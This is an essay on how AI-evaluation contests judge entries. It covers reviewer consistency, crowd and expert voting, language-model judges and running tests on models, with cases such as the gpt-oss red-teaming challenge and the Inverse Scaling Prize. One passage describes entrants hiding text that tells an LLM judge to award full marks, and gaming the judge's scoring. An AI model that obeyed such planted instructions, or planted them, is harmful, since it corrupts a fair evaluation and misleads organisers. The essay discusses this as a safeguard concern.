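Two committees can agree without either recognising good work, so Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the 2014 experiment, followed the papers for seven years. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, they report that reviewers' scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and restricting the comparison to accepted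 papers makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the result is a warning for contests, whose sponsors need judges who can tell excellent entries from good ones.

Growth does not seem to have made NeurIPS's decisions less consistent. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but the committees disagreed about as often. However, NeurIPS recruits more reviewers as it grows, while a contest with a fixed panel of seven judges has twice as many entries per judge when submissions double.

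Contest organisers could measure their own consistency cheaply by having a second panel of three rescore a random 60 of 600 entries. At half an hour per reading, this would take 90 hours, or $9,000 at $100 an hour, and would estimate a correlation of 0.56 with a standard error of about 0.09. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ordinary review records from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to estimate how often two committees would disagree. When it simulated three reviewers per paper, its estimate matched the disagreement that NeurIPS had measured in 2021. Organisers who collect several independent scores per entry could try the same method, which may be even cheaper because it doesn't need a second panel.

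Some errors remain after averaging many judges' scores. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl, 2016) reports on a competition for medical research grants at a leading university, in which 142 evaluators each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals. The study measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its combinations of subject terms had not appeared in earlier literature. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

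The study did not follow the proposals to see which succeeded, so it cannot show that the penalty for novelty was a mistake. Some novel proposals may have been less likely to work. But if judges do undervalue novelty, appointing more of them makes the problem worse. Suppose the panel deducts half a standard deviation from the score of a novel entry that would otherwise have an even chance of a prize. With three judges, its chance falls to about 24%. With nine, it falls to about 16%, because there is less random error that could lift the entry above the cutoff.

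Judges' tendency to mark down work in their own field is easier to correct. If deception researchers judge the deception entries while generalists judge the hacking entries, the deception entries may lose because their judges are stricter. Organisers can avoid this by giving every entry the same mix of specialists and generalists, or by comparing entries only within a track.

Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, compared experts' judgements of 537 new ventures with the ventures' outcomes. The ventures were in a mentoring programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and 251 experienced entrepreneurs, executives and investors had read short summaries of them and indicated which ones interested them. In sectors that depend heavily on research, the experts' interest predicted which ventures later brought a product to market, but it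 did not in other sectors, which included consumer and business software.

Short descriptions can therefore give experts enough information to pick out better projects, at least in some fields. It is unclear whether AI evaluations resemble those fields. They are software, and their success depends partly on whether anyone adopts them, but a specialist may be able to see from a design that a measurement cannot work. This is a reason to trust experts more when they reject a two-page design for a clear technical fault than when they predict which of several sound designs will be widely used.

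### Ten prizes for more than 600 entries

OpenAI's contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b shows the kind of entries a panel of expert judges must assess. It began on 5 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model, with a $500,000 prize fund, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI had published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so entrants could run it on their own computers without special access. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes the contest as rewarding vulnerabilities that nobody had identified before, including deceptive behaviour and ways around the model's safeguards.

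Teams of up to five people had 21 days and could submit one entry each, according to Turkmenportal. The ten winning teams would receive $50,000 each. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports final totals of more than 5,900 participants and 600 entries. MCML, a German research centre, had a team in the top 20.

The seven listed judges came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. They were volunteers, according to ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a participant's account of the closing symposium, where 15 teams presented their work. One winner, Holistic AI (2025), announced its prize on 23 September, so the judges had at most four weeks to choose. If three judges had spent half an hour on each entry, each of the seven would have needed about 130 hours, or more than three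 working weeks. People with full-time jobs are unlikely to have spent that long, so many entries probably got only a quick first look.

The limit of one entry per team helped, because teams couldn't improve their odds by submitting twenty variations. Equal prizes also helped, because the judges didn't have to decide which of the ten winners was best. With 600 entries, they would have had little basis for that decision.

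But the contest still had a sharp cut-off between tenth and eleventh place. With 600 entries, the gap between those two scores would typically be about 0.04 standard deviations, while the error in the average score of nine judges, at the level of agreement assumed earlier, is about 0.5 standard deviations. Whether a team received $50,000 or nothing could therefore depend on a difference less than a tenth as large as the panel's error. The organisers softened the cut-off by giving some runners-up honourable mentions, but a sponsor could go further and pay the top 30 teams for another month of work before choosing winners. That would cost more, but it would give the judges better evidence for the final decision.

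The leading entries also made different kinds of contributions. MCML's team investigated weaknesses in safeguards that depend on a model's reasoning, while Holistic AI compared testing a model alone with testing it as part of an agent. A sponsor who wants to repair the tested model may prefer an entry that finds a severe flaw, whereas one who wants better evaluations may prefer a method that works on other models. Equally skilled judges could disagree because they value these aims differently, and averaging their scores would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

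### The contest for tests of cognitive abilities

Google DeepMind and Kaggle's 2026 contest asked judges to assess evaluations. Burnell and Kelly explain that the $200,000 prize fund consisted of $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each of five tracks and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. Entries closed on 16 April and results were due on 1 June, so the judges had about six and a half weeks.

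The tracks covered learning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), attention, social cognition and executive functions such as planning. Under Burnell and Kelly's framework, testers should use unpublished test items and compare models with a representative sample of adults. A team could rarely do both in a month, so judges had to estimate how a test would perform once it was finished.

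One entry in the executive-functions track, described by Lothian (2026) in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, tests how well models schedule employees' shifts. Software computes the best possible schedule, so each answer gets an exact score from 0 to 100. The problems range from 105 to 3,360 shift assignments. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones. The best model scored 100 on small problems, 98.9 on medium ones and 53.8 on large ones, so only the large problems left it much room to improve.

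The other entry, the farm and battle games by zxsimon and a teammate, won a track prize. It tested flexibility more directly than the scheduling test did, because the rules or goals changed partway through. In one game, a model wrote that it should have gathered gold early instead of committing entirely to a farm, but it kept building the farm. All five people who tried the games found them easy. This suggests a real difference between people and the models that failed, though the five are far from a representative sample.

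Judges who care most about exact scoring might choose the scheduling test, while those who want to isolate a recognisable mental ability might choose the games. Neither choice would be an error unless the sponsor had said which quality mattered more. The judges could not have learned from the write-ups alone whether success at either test predicts anything outside it.

Judges also struggle to assess entries that draw on expertise they lack. *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026), by two Kaggle staff members, describes a benchmark by an engineer in Turkey with 20 years' experience of wastewater treatment. He knew of fatal accidents that happened because workers had not followed safety procedures, and his benchmark tested whether AI could help prevent them. A panel of AI researchers could check whether his code ran, but not whether his answers were right. A sponsor who invites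 entries from unusual fields therefore has to find judges with expertise in those fields, perhaps after the entries arrive.

### The dispute over a winning entry

Critics said that one of the $25,000 winners was AI-generated filler. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an article on nocode.tech, reports that a discussion of the entry on the forum Hacker News drew 224 comments within hours. The article describes the disputed entry as separate from GAUGE, a grand-prize-winning benchmark by Eros GenAI that measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty.

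The article is weak support for this allegation. It doesn't identify the disputed entry, quote from it or include a reply from the organisers, and it uses the story to recommend software platforms. It implies that AI judged the contest but offers no evidence. During the contest, Kang said that AI was not very good at judging innovation and creativity, and that the work still needed human experts. These comments make fully automated judging less likely, but they don't show how the disputed entry was judged.

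The critics' charge also combines the question of how an entry's description was written with the question of whether its test is valid. An entrant can use AI to write a clumsy description of a valid test, and an elegant description written by hand doesn't make a test valid. A sponsor should care mainly about whether the test works. Someone could run the entry to check for signs of real failure, such as results that nobody can reproduce, code that doesn't do what the description claims, or test items with wrong answers.

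The dispute can do harm even if the allegation is false, because skilled people who believe that judges cannot tell careful work from filler have less reason to spend a month on an entry. Organisers could reduce that suspicion by publishing each winner's score on each criterion and a short explanation of what the judges checked.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle have since started a contest that relies less on taste. It opened on 24 November 2026, alongside a benchmark of 544 prompts that tests how reliably models answer simple questions (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). Entrants have three weeks to find tasks that leading models still fail, and prizes total $50,000 (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If a question has an obvious right answer, a judge can see whether a model gets it wrong, but the organisers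 still have to decide whether the failure matters.

### When entries cost almost nothing to write

Piezunka and Dahlander (2015), in *Distant Search, Narrow Attention*, analysed 105,127 suggestions that outsiders had made to 922 organisations. The organisations were more likely to take up suggestions close to what they already knew, and this tendency was stronger when they had more suggestions to deal with. The study did not measure whether the neglected suggestions were any good, but it suggests that a contest sponsor who attracts more people in the hope of unusual ideas may become less likely to choose such ideas.

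AI makes this problem worse by lowering the cost of an entry. If a model can produce a plausible submission for $5, entering a contest with a $25,000 prize pays off on average whenever the chance of winning exceeds one in 5,000. Polish also becomes a weaker sign of quality, because a clear, well-organised write-up no longer shows that somebody spent time on it. Judges who still rely on polish will have a lower ρ than before.

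Filler can lower the expected quality of a contest's winner even if it never wins. Suppose judges have time for 900 readings and receive 300 serious entries. They can read each three times, and the expected winner is 2.03 standard deviations above the average serious entry. If 600 filler entries also arrive, the judges can read each entry only once. Even if they never choose filler, the expected winner falls to 1.44 standard deviations above that average, because judges compare the serious entries less accurately after one reading than after three.

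OpenAI's Parameter Golf was a contest to train the best small language model. Each entry, including its code, had to fit in 16 megabytes and train within ten minutes on eight powerful chips. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries in eight weeks. The vast majority of them mentioned using AI coding agents.

Even in Parameter Golf, where a program could score each model by how well it predicted unseen text, somebody had to check that entries followed the rules. Some of the best entries used methods close to the limit of what the rules allowed. An average of about 36 entries arrived each day, but on some days there were hundreds. At 20 minutes each, checking 300 entries would take one person 100 hours, or more than two working weeks. OpenAI's staff could not inspect everything and keep the rankings up to date, so they built an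 AI tool that flagged entries for human review.

Many entries were small changes to the current leaders, which spread good ideas quickly but also spread bad ones. Some entries broke the rules and got unusually high scores, and other people's agents then copied their approach. Such heavy-tailed errors can ruin a large contest, and copying makes them more common near the top of the rankings, where they do the most damage. A sponsor should therefore check high-scoring entries first and quickly remove invalid ones from public view.

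In the main part of the contest, OpenAI staff reproduced every entry on the leaderboard of record-breaking results. In the part for experimental approaches, they looked mainly for technical interest, and their three favourites were not necessarily the best performers. Separating the parts let OpenAI reward unusual ideas without claiming that they performed best. It also spared novel entries from having to beat months of small improvements to the standard approach.

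AI agents also made speculative ideas easier to try, and half of the entries on the experimental leaderboard beat the basic model OpenAI supplied. One participant and an AI agent published a running guide to the contest, and review tools from other participants appeared to help newcomers follow the rules. The contest's main aim was to let people experience research, and it also helped OpenAI find talented people. Many modest entries were therefore less of a problem for OpenAI than they would be for a sponsor seeking one excellent evaluation.

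Academic conferences are under similar pressure. In November 2026, the page *STOC 2027 Submissions* listed 1,665 submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The two previous meetings had drawn about 800. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The increase does not show how many of the additional papers are poor, since AI has also produced important results in the field.

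STOC's rules try to discourage weak submissions. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Reviewers and authors may both use AI. The video requirement is the most useful of these rules for an evaluation contest. An entrant who can explain in five minutes why a high score on a test would indicate deception, and what else could produce that score, has done some of the thinking that judges need to assess. But public submissions would leak the test items, and having to speak on camera may put off people who are shy or less fluent in the judges' language.

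A quick first check can recover most of the time lost to filler. In the example with 300 serious entries and 600 pieces of filler, suppose a check takes a tenth as long as a full reading, catches all the filler and wrongly rejects one serious entry in ten at random. That leaves time to read the remaining 270 entries three times each, and the expected winner is 2.01 standard deviations above average, almost as good as with no filler. The result is much worse if the check tends to reject the most unusual serious entries. An organiser can test for this by fully reading a random sample of the rejected entries, including those that a language model rejected.

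## How well crowds and language models pick the best entries

If three experts each spend half an hour on each of 600 entries, the reading takes 900 hours, and few panels have that much time. Organisers can get many more readings by asking the public, the entrants or a language model to judge. Each of these judges may be less accurate than an expert, so their usefulness depends on how accurate their combined scores are.

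### When many weak judges match a few strong ones

Averaging judges' scores cancels out much of their error if the errors are independent. By the formula for averaged scores, three specialists who each have an accuracy of 0.7 reach about 0.86 together, and so do thirty members of the public who each have an accuracy of only 0.3.

Errors that everyone shares do not cancel. For example, Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw ideas in the fuzzy front end*, found that wordier descriptions make ideas seem more creative. Let true quality have a variance of 1 across entries, the voters' shared bias a variance of b, and each voter's own error a variance of e. The accuracy of k voters together is then

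ρ = 1/√(1 + b + e/k).

As k grows, e/k shrinks towards zero but b stays the same, so accuracy can never exceed 1/√(1 + b). If voters still have an accuracy of 0.3 each, but their shared taste for polish has twice the variance of true quality (b = 2 and e is about 8.1), thirty of them together reach 0.55 and 3,000 reach 0.58, which is the ceiling. A specialist with an accuracy of 0.7 would do better than all 3,000 together.

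A more varied crowd can raise the ceiling. Averaging the scores of two large crowds with equally strong but unrelated biases halves the shared variance and raises the ceiling to 0.71. An organiser with 3,000 hackers voting should therefore recruit teachers or accountants before more hackers.

### Five ways to ask a crowd

| Method | What each person does | What determines the ranking |
|---|---|---|
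| Simple vote | Gives entries a thumbs up or down | Share of positive votes |
| Rating scale | Scores each entry, sometimes on several criteria | Average score |
| Idea market | Trades shares in entries, usually with play money | Final price |
| Pairwise choice | Repeatedly picks the better of two entries | A statistical model fitted to the choices |
| Marking the worst | Spreads a few negative votes over the weakest entries | Fewest negative votes |

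Simple votes are quick, but they may measure popularity instead of quality. *The Effect of Rating Scales on Decision Quality and User Attitudes* (Riedl, Blohm and colleagues, 2012) compared three ways of judging ideas for improving SAP's business software. In the experiment, 313 people, mostly students, judged 24 ideas. One group gave a thumbs up or down, another gave one to five stars, and a third rated novelty, value, feasibility and elaboration separately.

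The third group's ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with an expert panel's ranking in the first analysis, and 0.47 in a later paper by some of the same researchers. The thumbs and star rankings, which came from about 200 people in total, had a correlation of 0.97 with each other but almost none with the experts' ranking (0.04 and 0.08). The third group may have come closer to the experts partly because it scored the same four qualities as they did. Still, a single thumbs up is unlikely to show what a voter thinks of an entry's feasibility.

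In an idea market, the price of an entry rises as people buy shares in it, so the final price reflects the traders' combined opinion. In *Rate or Trade?* (2016), Blohm, Riedl and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people either to rate 24 SAP ideas on several criteria or to trade them over two weeks. Each trader received 5,000 units of play money to bet on whether an idea was among the five best, with 100 units paid for a correct contract and nothing for a wrong one. The researchers measured the ideas' quality by combining the views of an 11-member jury, a market among four experts, and five focus groups of experienced users.

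Individual raters averaged 5.93 on a score that rewarded correct sorting of good and bad ideas, while individual traders averaged 2.31. Raters also spent less time on the site (about 79 minutes, compared with 171 for traders) and found their method easier to use.

Most of this advantage disappeared when Blohm and colleagues combined each group's answers. The averaged ratings and the final prices sorted good from bad ideas equally well, and the ratings gave only a slightly better full ranking. The ratings were clearly ahead when the researchers repeated the comparison 24 times, leaving out a different idea each time. But those repetitions used nearly the same data, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on new ideas.

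A market also needs some result to settle the bets. If the sponsor uses an expert panel's verdict, traders earn money by predicting the panel's opinion, including its mistakes. The market would be more informative if the sponsor used an observable result, such as whether a second team could reproduce an entry's scores.

Pairwise choice avoids the problem that some judges are stricter than others. A strict judge may give two entries 3 and 4 while a lenient one gives them 7 and 8, but both prefer the same entry. In a common statistical model, each entry has a strength s, and entry A beats entry B with probability

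s_A/(s_A + s_B).

The organiser finds the entry strengths that best fit the recorded choices. With 600 entries there are 179,700 possible pairs, so the organiser has to choose which comparisons to request.

### Asking for the worst instead of the best

People seem to recognise bad ideas more easily than good ones. Blohm and colleagues' raters averaged 4.24 on the eight worst ideas and 1.69 on the eight best. *High-Speed Idea Filtering with the Bag of Lemons* (Klein and Garcia, 2015) presents a voting method based on this difference.

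Past and current members of a university research laboratory judged 48 ideas for making it more productive. An expert committee had already judged 19 of the ideas good or excellent. Three groups of about 20 people each used a different method and were paid for accuracy. The first group rated every idea from 1 to 5, the second gave ten "stars" to the ideas most likely to be excellent, and the third gave ten "lemons" to those least likely to be. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen good idea above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing would score 0.5.

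| Method | Accuracy | Average minutes per person |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the worst | 0.89 | 24 |
| Rating every idea | 0.74 | 75 |
| Marking the best | 0.62 | 25 |

Klein and Garcia's explanation is that one serious fault is enough to reject an idea, whereas an excellent idea has to be good in every respect. This probably applies to evaluations too. A programmer who knows no biology can reject a biology test if its scoring code accepts a blank answer, but can't tell whether a test with working code is excellent.

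The method is better suited to making a shortlist than to choosing winners. An outstanding entry and a sound one may both receive no lemons, so the count cannot separate them. About 40% of the ideas in this experiment counted as good, so finding them was a much easier task than finding ten winners among 600 entries. *When Crowds Give You Lemons* (2018) describes a version that also shows each voter a wider variety of ideas. It cut the pool in half and kept 94% of the top ideas, while a random cut would have kept about 50%.

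### Showing judges the doubtful entries

Organisers can also get more from a crowd by choosing which entries each person sees. If 20 people have already rejected an entry, another opinion on it is much less useful than an opinion on an entry near the cut-off. *Adaptive Idea Screening Using Consumers* (Toubia and Florès, 2007) presents a method that uses earlier judges' answers to choose which ideas the next judge sees.

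Suppose an organiser wants the ten best of 100 ideas. Each person sees ten ideas and says whether each is good. After each person answers, software estimates what share of people would approve of each idea and puts the ten highest in a provisional top group. It then calculates the chance that each idea is in the wrong group and shows the next person the ten ideas with the highest chance.

For example, suppose the lowest estimate in the top group is 70% approval, and every level of approval was equally likely before any judging. An idea outside the group with two approvals from three people then has about a 35% chance of deserving 70% or more. An idea with one approval from ten people has about a 1 in 20,000 chance, so the next judge should see the first idea.

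*Misclassification minimization and applications* (Florès, 2011), a patent on adaptive screening, reports simulations with 100 ideas in which the method found about eight of the true top ten after 50 people had answered. When each person saw a random set of ideas instead, the number found levelled off at just under six after 125 to 150 people.

The gain was smaller in a survey of 475 women about buying hair colour. On average, random selection found 5.38 of the top ten ideas and adaptive screening found 6.33. A version that started from the assumption that most ideas were unpopular found 6.75, though it also had more respondents. The "true" top ten came from all respondents' answers combined, so the result shows that the method can predict a larger crowd's favourites from a smaller group's answers, but not that those favourites would succeed in shops. Cui, Peng and Florès (2015), in *Selecting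 ideas for new product development*, also found adaptive screening more reliable than a traditional test that presents ideas one at a time. Florès has a commercial interest in the method, so a test by researchers without one would be useful.

Adaptive screening can discard a good idea after a few unlucky answers. If the first three people reject an idea, its estimated approval drops to 20%, and the software may rarely show it again. Toubia and Florès reduce this risk by adding some randomness to the calculated chances. In an evaluation contest, the same problem could affect a deception test by a fraud investigator if it puzzles the first three AI researchers who read it. A sponsor could have at least five people with different backgrounds read every entry before the software starts to choose.

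### Where crowds and experts disagree

Agreement with experts is a convenient measure of a crowd's accuracy, but a crowd may know things that experts don't. *Wisdom or Madness?* (Mollick and Nanda, 2016) compared crowd and expert judgments of theatre projects that had sought money from the public on Kickstarter. According to *Experts vs. Crowds* (Roberto, 2014), the sample contained 120 projects that each sought at least $10,000. Sixty had missed their target, 40 had just reached it and 20 had exceeded it. Thirty theatre experts judged the same projects.

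The crowd and the experts largely agreed. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down, and those projects did about as well as the ones both groups liked. A contest that relies on experts alone may therefore reject some good entries. But the comparison of outcomes covers only funded projects, so it cannot show how many good projects the crowd did not fund.

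Florès found much less agreement about the hair-colour ideas. Seven cosmetics experts rated them, and their top ten shared an average of 2.89 ideas with the consumers' top ten. Two random lists would have shared about 1.5, while lists from different groups of consumers shared 5.11. Experts liked a computer simulation of a buyer with her new hair colour, but consumers preferred a label showing how well the product worked on grey hair. Florès suggests that experts respond more to clever solutions and consumers to strong needs.

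Sales are a better test of who is right. Kornish and Ulrich (2014) studied 160 products from the online store of Quirky, a company that developed products from its members' ideas. According to the American Marketing Association's *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (2017), they showed the original ideas to a panel of consumers and a panel of product experts, none of whom knew Quirky's products. The consumers rated how likely they were to buy each product from 1 to 5. Their ratings predicted sales better than the experts' did, and about 20 consumers were enough for a reliable prediction.

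Consumers predicted sales well because they were the people who would buy the products, so their success doesn't imply that the public should choose AI evaluations. The users of an evaluation are the staff who test models at AI companies and government institutes. The equivalent of Kornish and Ulrich's consumer panel would be 20 of these testers, each saying how likely they are to run an entry on their next model. Their answers could help predict whether anyone will use the entry, but testers can be as wrong as anyone about whether it is valid.

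### When entrants judge each other

In a sprint, the other teams are the quickest source of judges. If each of 40 teams scores five rival entries, every entry gets five scores in an afternoon. These judges also know the topic and have just tried to build something similar.

When teams score each other's entries, each team can improve its own chances by marking down strong rivals. If four teams give an entry 8 out of 10 and a rival gives it 1, the average falls from 8 to 6.6, and the entry could easily miss out on a prize. The median stays at 8, so using it protects against one dishonest score, but not against three teams working together.

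A stronger safeguard is to divide the teams into two halves with separate prizes and have each half score only the other's entries. No team can then help itself by lowering a score. But the two halves may differ in quality, so a good entry may lose in the stronger half while a worse one wins in the other. Teams also have little reason to read carefully when the scores they give don't affect their own chances of winning. To encourage careful reading, organisers could have specialists score a few entries in advance and give a small prize to the teams whose scores come closest to the specialists'.

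Visible vote counts cause a different problem, because voters can copy the crowd. If two equally good entries start with one vote each, and each voter chooses an entry with a probability equal to its current share of the votes, there is about a 50% chance that one entry will have at least three quarters of the votes by the time there are 100. If the voters chose independently, the chance would be less than one in a million. An early vote from a team's friends can therefore decide which of two equal entries looks far better.

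Seeing other people's opinions can sometimes help. In Blohm and colleagues' market, traders who followed rising prices were somewhat better at recognising the top ideas. But those traders stood to gain from being right, while voters in a sprint usually have nothing to gain or lose. Organisers should hide the vote count until voting closes and show entries in a different random order to each voter.

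Judging can also help people think of ideas. *Crowding-Out or Crowding-In?* found that employees of a manufacturing company made more suggestions after evaluating colleagues' ideas, especially when the topic was unfamiliar to them. A heavy load of evaluations weakened the effect but didn't reverse it. The study also ruled out that evaluators were simply plagiarising what they had read.

Most sprints would miss this benefit because judging comes after teams submit their work. Organisers could have teams review one-page designs from another track on the first morning, while they can still change their plans. A team working on hacking tests might then borrow a method from a deception test. In the company, the effect was strongest on the day of the evaluation, so even a weekend sprint may be long enough.

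### Language models as judges

A language model can read every entry for very little money. If each entry and its code come to 20,000 tokens, 600 entries come to 12 million. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, reading them all once costs $36, excluding the model's written comments. Paying a specialist $100 an hour to spend half an hour on each entry costs $30,000. Whether to use a model therefore depends mainly on whether its scores are accurate enough.

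Evidence that predates the current generation of models suggests that software is more useful for rejecting weak ideas than for choosing winners. *Can AI Help in Ideation?* reports tests of statistical models on ideas from crowdsourcing contests. The best model could remove 44% of the ideas, including 14% of the good ones. A more cautious two-step method removed 21% without losing any first-place winner. In a contest with 600 entries, that would save judges from reading about 126.

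These results show that software can predict which ideas experts will reject, so it may also reproduce the experts' mistakes. Unusual wording was one of the most useful signals in the study, and the model screened out ideas that had it. This could harm a contest meant to attract outsiders, because a fraud investigator is likely to describe a deception test in different words from an AI researcher. An organiser could protect such entries by having a person read any that the software rejects mainly for their wording.

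Unlike those statistical models, current language models can follow an argument and inspect code, but they have biases too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A contest could have the same problem if entrants wrote their submissions with the model that judges them.

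Even a moderate preference by a model for its own writing could change a shortlist considerably. Suppose a model wrote half of 600 entries, these are as good as the rest on average, and the same model, as judge, scores them half a standard deviation too high. About 43 of the 60 shortlisted entries would then be the model's, compared with about 30 in a fair selection.

Asking the same model a hundred times would not remove its preference for its own writing. Repetition averages out random variation between answers, but this preference affects all of them, just as a taste for polish is shared across voters. Using models from several companies helps only if their biases differ, which is uncertain because they are trained on much of the same text. A better safeguard is to have specialists score 50 randomly chosen entries without seeing the model's scores. The organiser can then measure how well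 the two sets of scores agree, and whether the model scores AI-written entries higher than the specialists do.

Entrants can also tailor their submissions to the model judging them. A submission might contain hidden text instructing the model to give it full marks, or use phrases that the model tends to score highly. Organisers can remove hidden text and keep the scoring instructions secret, but entrants with access to the same model can still test many versions of a write-up and submit the one it scores highest. This is another reason to use a model's score to decide how closely a person should look at an entry, rather than to award the prize.

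A language model's assessment of an entry is more trustworthy when a person can check it. For example, a model might identify the line where the scoring code rejects a correct answer, or an existing benchmark that the entry closely resembles. A specialist can confirm either claim in a few minutes, but has nothing to check if the model only rates the entry 8 out of 10 for validity.

### Which judges suit which qualities

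Crowds do best when people can see a fault for themselves or are reporting their own needs. Specialists are necessary when an entry can look convincing and still be wrong. Headroom and reproducibility depend mainly on how models score on the test, so running it is a much better way to judge them than asking for opinions.

| Question about an entry | Suitable judges | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is it incomplete, unclear or plainly broken? | A crowd marking the worst, or a language model | One visible fault is enough |
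| Does the behaviour it tests cause people trouble? | People who use AI models every day | They have experienced the problem |
| Would anyone run it? | About 20 people who test models for a living | They are the likely users |
| Does it add to existing tests? | Specialists, helped by a model's search for similar work | Voters rarely know the existing tests |
| Does it measure what it claims to? | Specialists in the skill or behaviour | A plausible story can mislead a whole crowd |
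| Could it help someone cause serious harm? | A few vetted specialists | Public voting would reveal the dangerous material |

Open voting also increases leakage, even for harmless tests, because voters have to see what they are judging. A sponsor can limit this by showing voters a one-page summary without the test items or answers, but then they can't find faults in the scoring code. Sending full entries to an outside company's language model can leak them too, so a sponsor may prefer to run a model on its own computers.

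A contest sponsor with 600 harmless entries could divide the summaries into 12 batches of 50 and have 20 volunteers mark the worst in each batch. At two minutes a summary, this would take the volunteers 400 hours. If three specialists would otherwise have spent half an hour each on every entry, removing half the entries would save them 450 hours. This makes sense when specialists are scarce and volunteers are plentiful, but much less so if the volunteers would otherwise spend those hours building evaluations.

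## Testing entries by running them on models

Organisers can run an entry on models to find out how the models score, rather than rely on judges' predictions. Most things that contests collect are harder to test. A toy company has to make a toy to learn whether it sells, whereas a finished evaluation can run on a dozen models in an afternoon. Putting 1,000 questions of 200 tokens each to ten models costs about $6 at the $3 per million tokens assumed earlier, excluding the models' answers. Tests of agents cost more, but even the $250 run estimated earlier for a set of games costs less than three hours of a specialist's time.

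### Four checks

Software does the format check by confirming that the files load, every question has an answer and the entry contains enough questions. It should also run the scoring code on a blank answer, which should earn no marks, and on the entrant's own reference answer, which should earn full marks. Otherwise, a scoring script that rejects correct answers can make an easy test look very hard.

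Next, people answer a sample of the questions without seeing the answer key. If they disagree with the key, either the key is wrong or the question is unclear. Even if they agree with the key on all 50 questions in a small sample, up to about 6% of the key's answers could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level.

The organisers then run the entry on public models to see whether its scores distinguish between them. More questions make it easier to tell models apart. If a model gets about half the questions right, its score has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points with 300 questions and 1.6 with 1,000.

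Finally, the organisers run the entry on withheld models, which entrants cannot use. This guards against overfitting, which happens when an entrant tries many versions of a test and keeps the one that gives the desired result on the available models. For example, suppose an entrant wants a test on which larger models do worse, but the scores of the four available models differ only by chance. The scores will fall with each increase in model size one time in 24. An entrant who tries 24 independent versions therefore has a 64% chance of getting this pattern at least once. If the organisers run that version on four withheld models, the pattern has a 4% chance of appearing again.

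### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models do better than smaller ones at most tasks. In 2022 and 2023, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000 for tasks at which larger models do worse. Such tasks matter for alignment because developers first train language models to predict text, which is not quite what users want from them. Building bigger models will not fix a failure that gets worse as prediction improves.

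Entrants to the contest described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) submitted at least 300 examples, an argument for the task's importance, and graphs showing how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. Seventeen volunteers helped review the entries.

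The first round drew 50 entries and the second 49, for a total of 99. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports just over eighty unique submissions, which suggests that some entrants submitted the same task twice. The rules encouraged this by giving entrants reviewers' comments and results from several models after the first round, and letting them improve their task and enter again.

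The organisers gave 11 third prizes, one more than planned. Four went to first-round entries (8% of that round's entries) and seven to second-round entries (14%). Feedback may have helped raise the success rate, but the difference is only about one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Feedback on how a withheld model performs also lets entrants adjust their entries to suit it, so organisers should keep at least one model back until the final round.

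For the withheld models, Anthropic supplied unreleased research models and DeepMind ran the entries on its Gopher and Chinchilla models. On most of the winning tasks, larger models did worse in the majority of model families, including families that entrants could not use. The winners are therefore unlikely to have just found a quirk of GPT-3.

The human check was especially important because wrong answer keys can produce inverse scaling. If someone swapped "true" and "false" in the key to a set of easy questions, better models would get lower scores. The organisers therefore had crowd workers with internet access answer at least 50 examples from each winning task. Their answers matched the key on 98% to 100% of the examples. A few answers in the keys could still be wrong, but too few to explain why larger models scored well below random guessing on several tasks.

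Nobody won a second prize or the grand prize, so about $195,000 went unspent. McKenzie and colleagues explain that many tasks showed inverse scaling but did not show convincingly that the failure would have serious real-world consequences. In one winning task, Redefine, the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as setting π to 462, and larger models more often fall back on the usual meaning. Running models on the task is enough to show this failure, but to show that it matters, an entrant might have had to build a realistic case, such as a financial assistant that misreports a company's debts because it ignores the definitions in a contract.

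### Trends that reversed

Wei and colleagues ran the eleven winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, using the contest's prompts and scoring. The largest PaLM model took about 4.5 times as much computing to train as any model in the contest. On six tasks the trend was U-shaped: performance fell as models grew, then rose again.

| Task | What the model has to do | Trend on PaLM as size increases |
|---|---|---|
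| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Falls, then rises |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quotation a different ending | Falls, then rises |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain an added "not" | Falls, then rises |
| Modus Tollens | Conclude that P is false from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | Falls, then rises |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Falls, then rises |
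| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not by its result | Falls, then rises |
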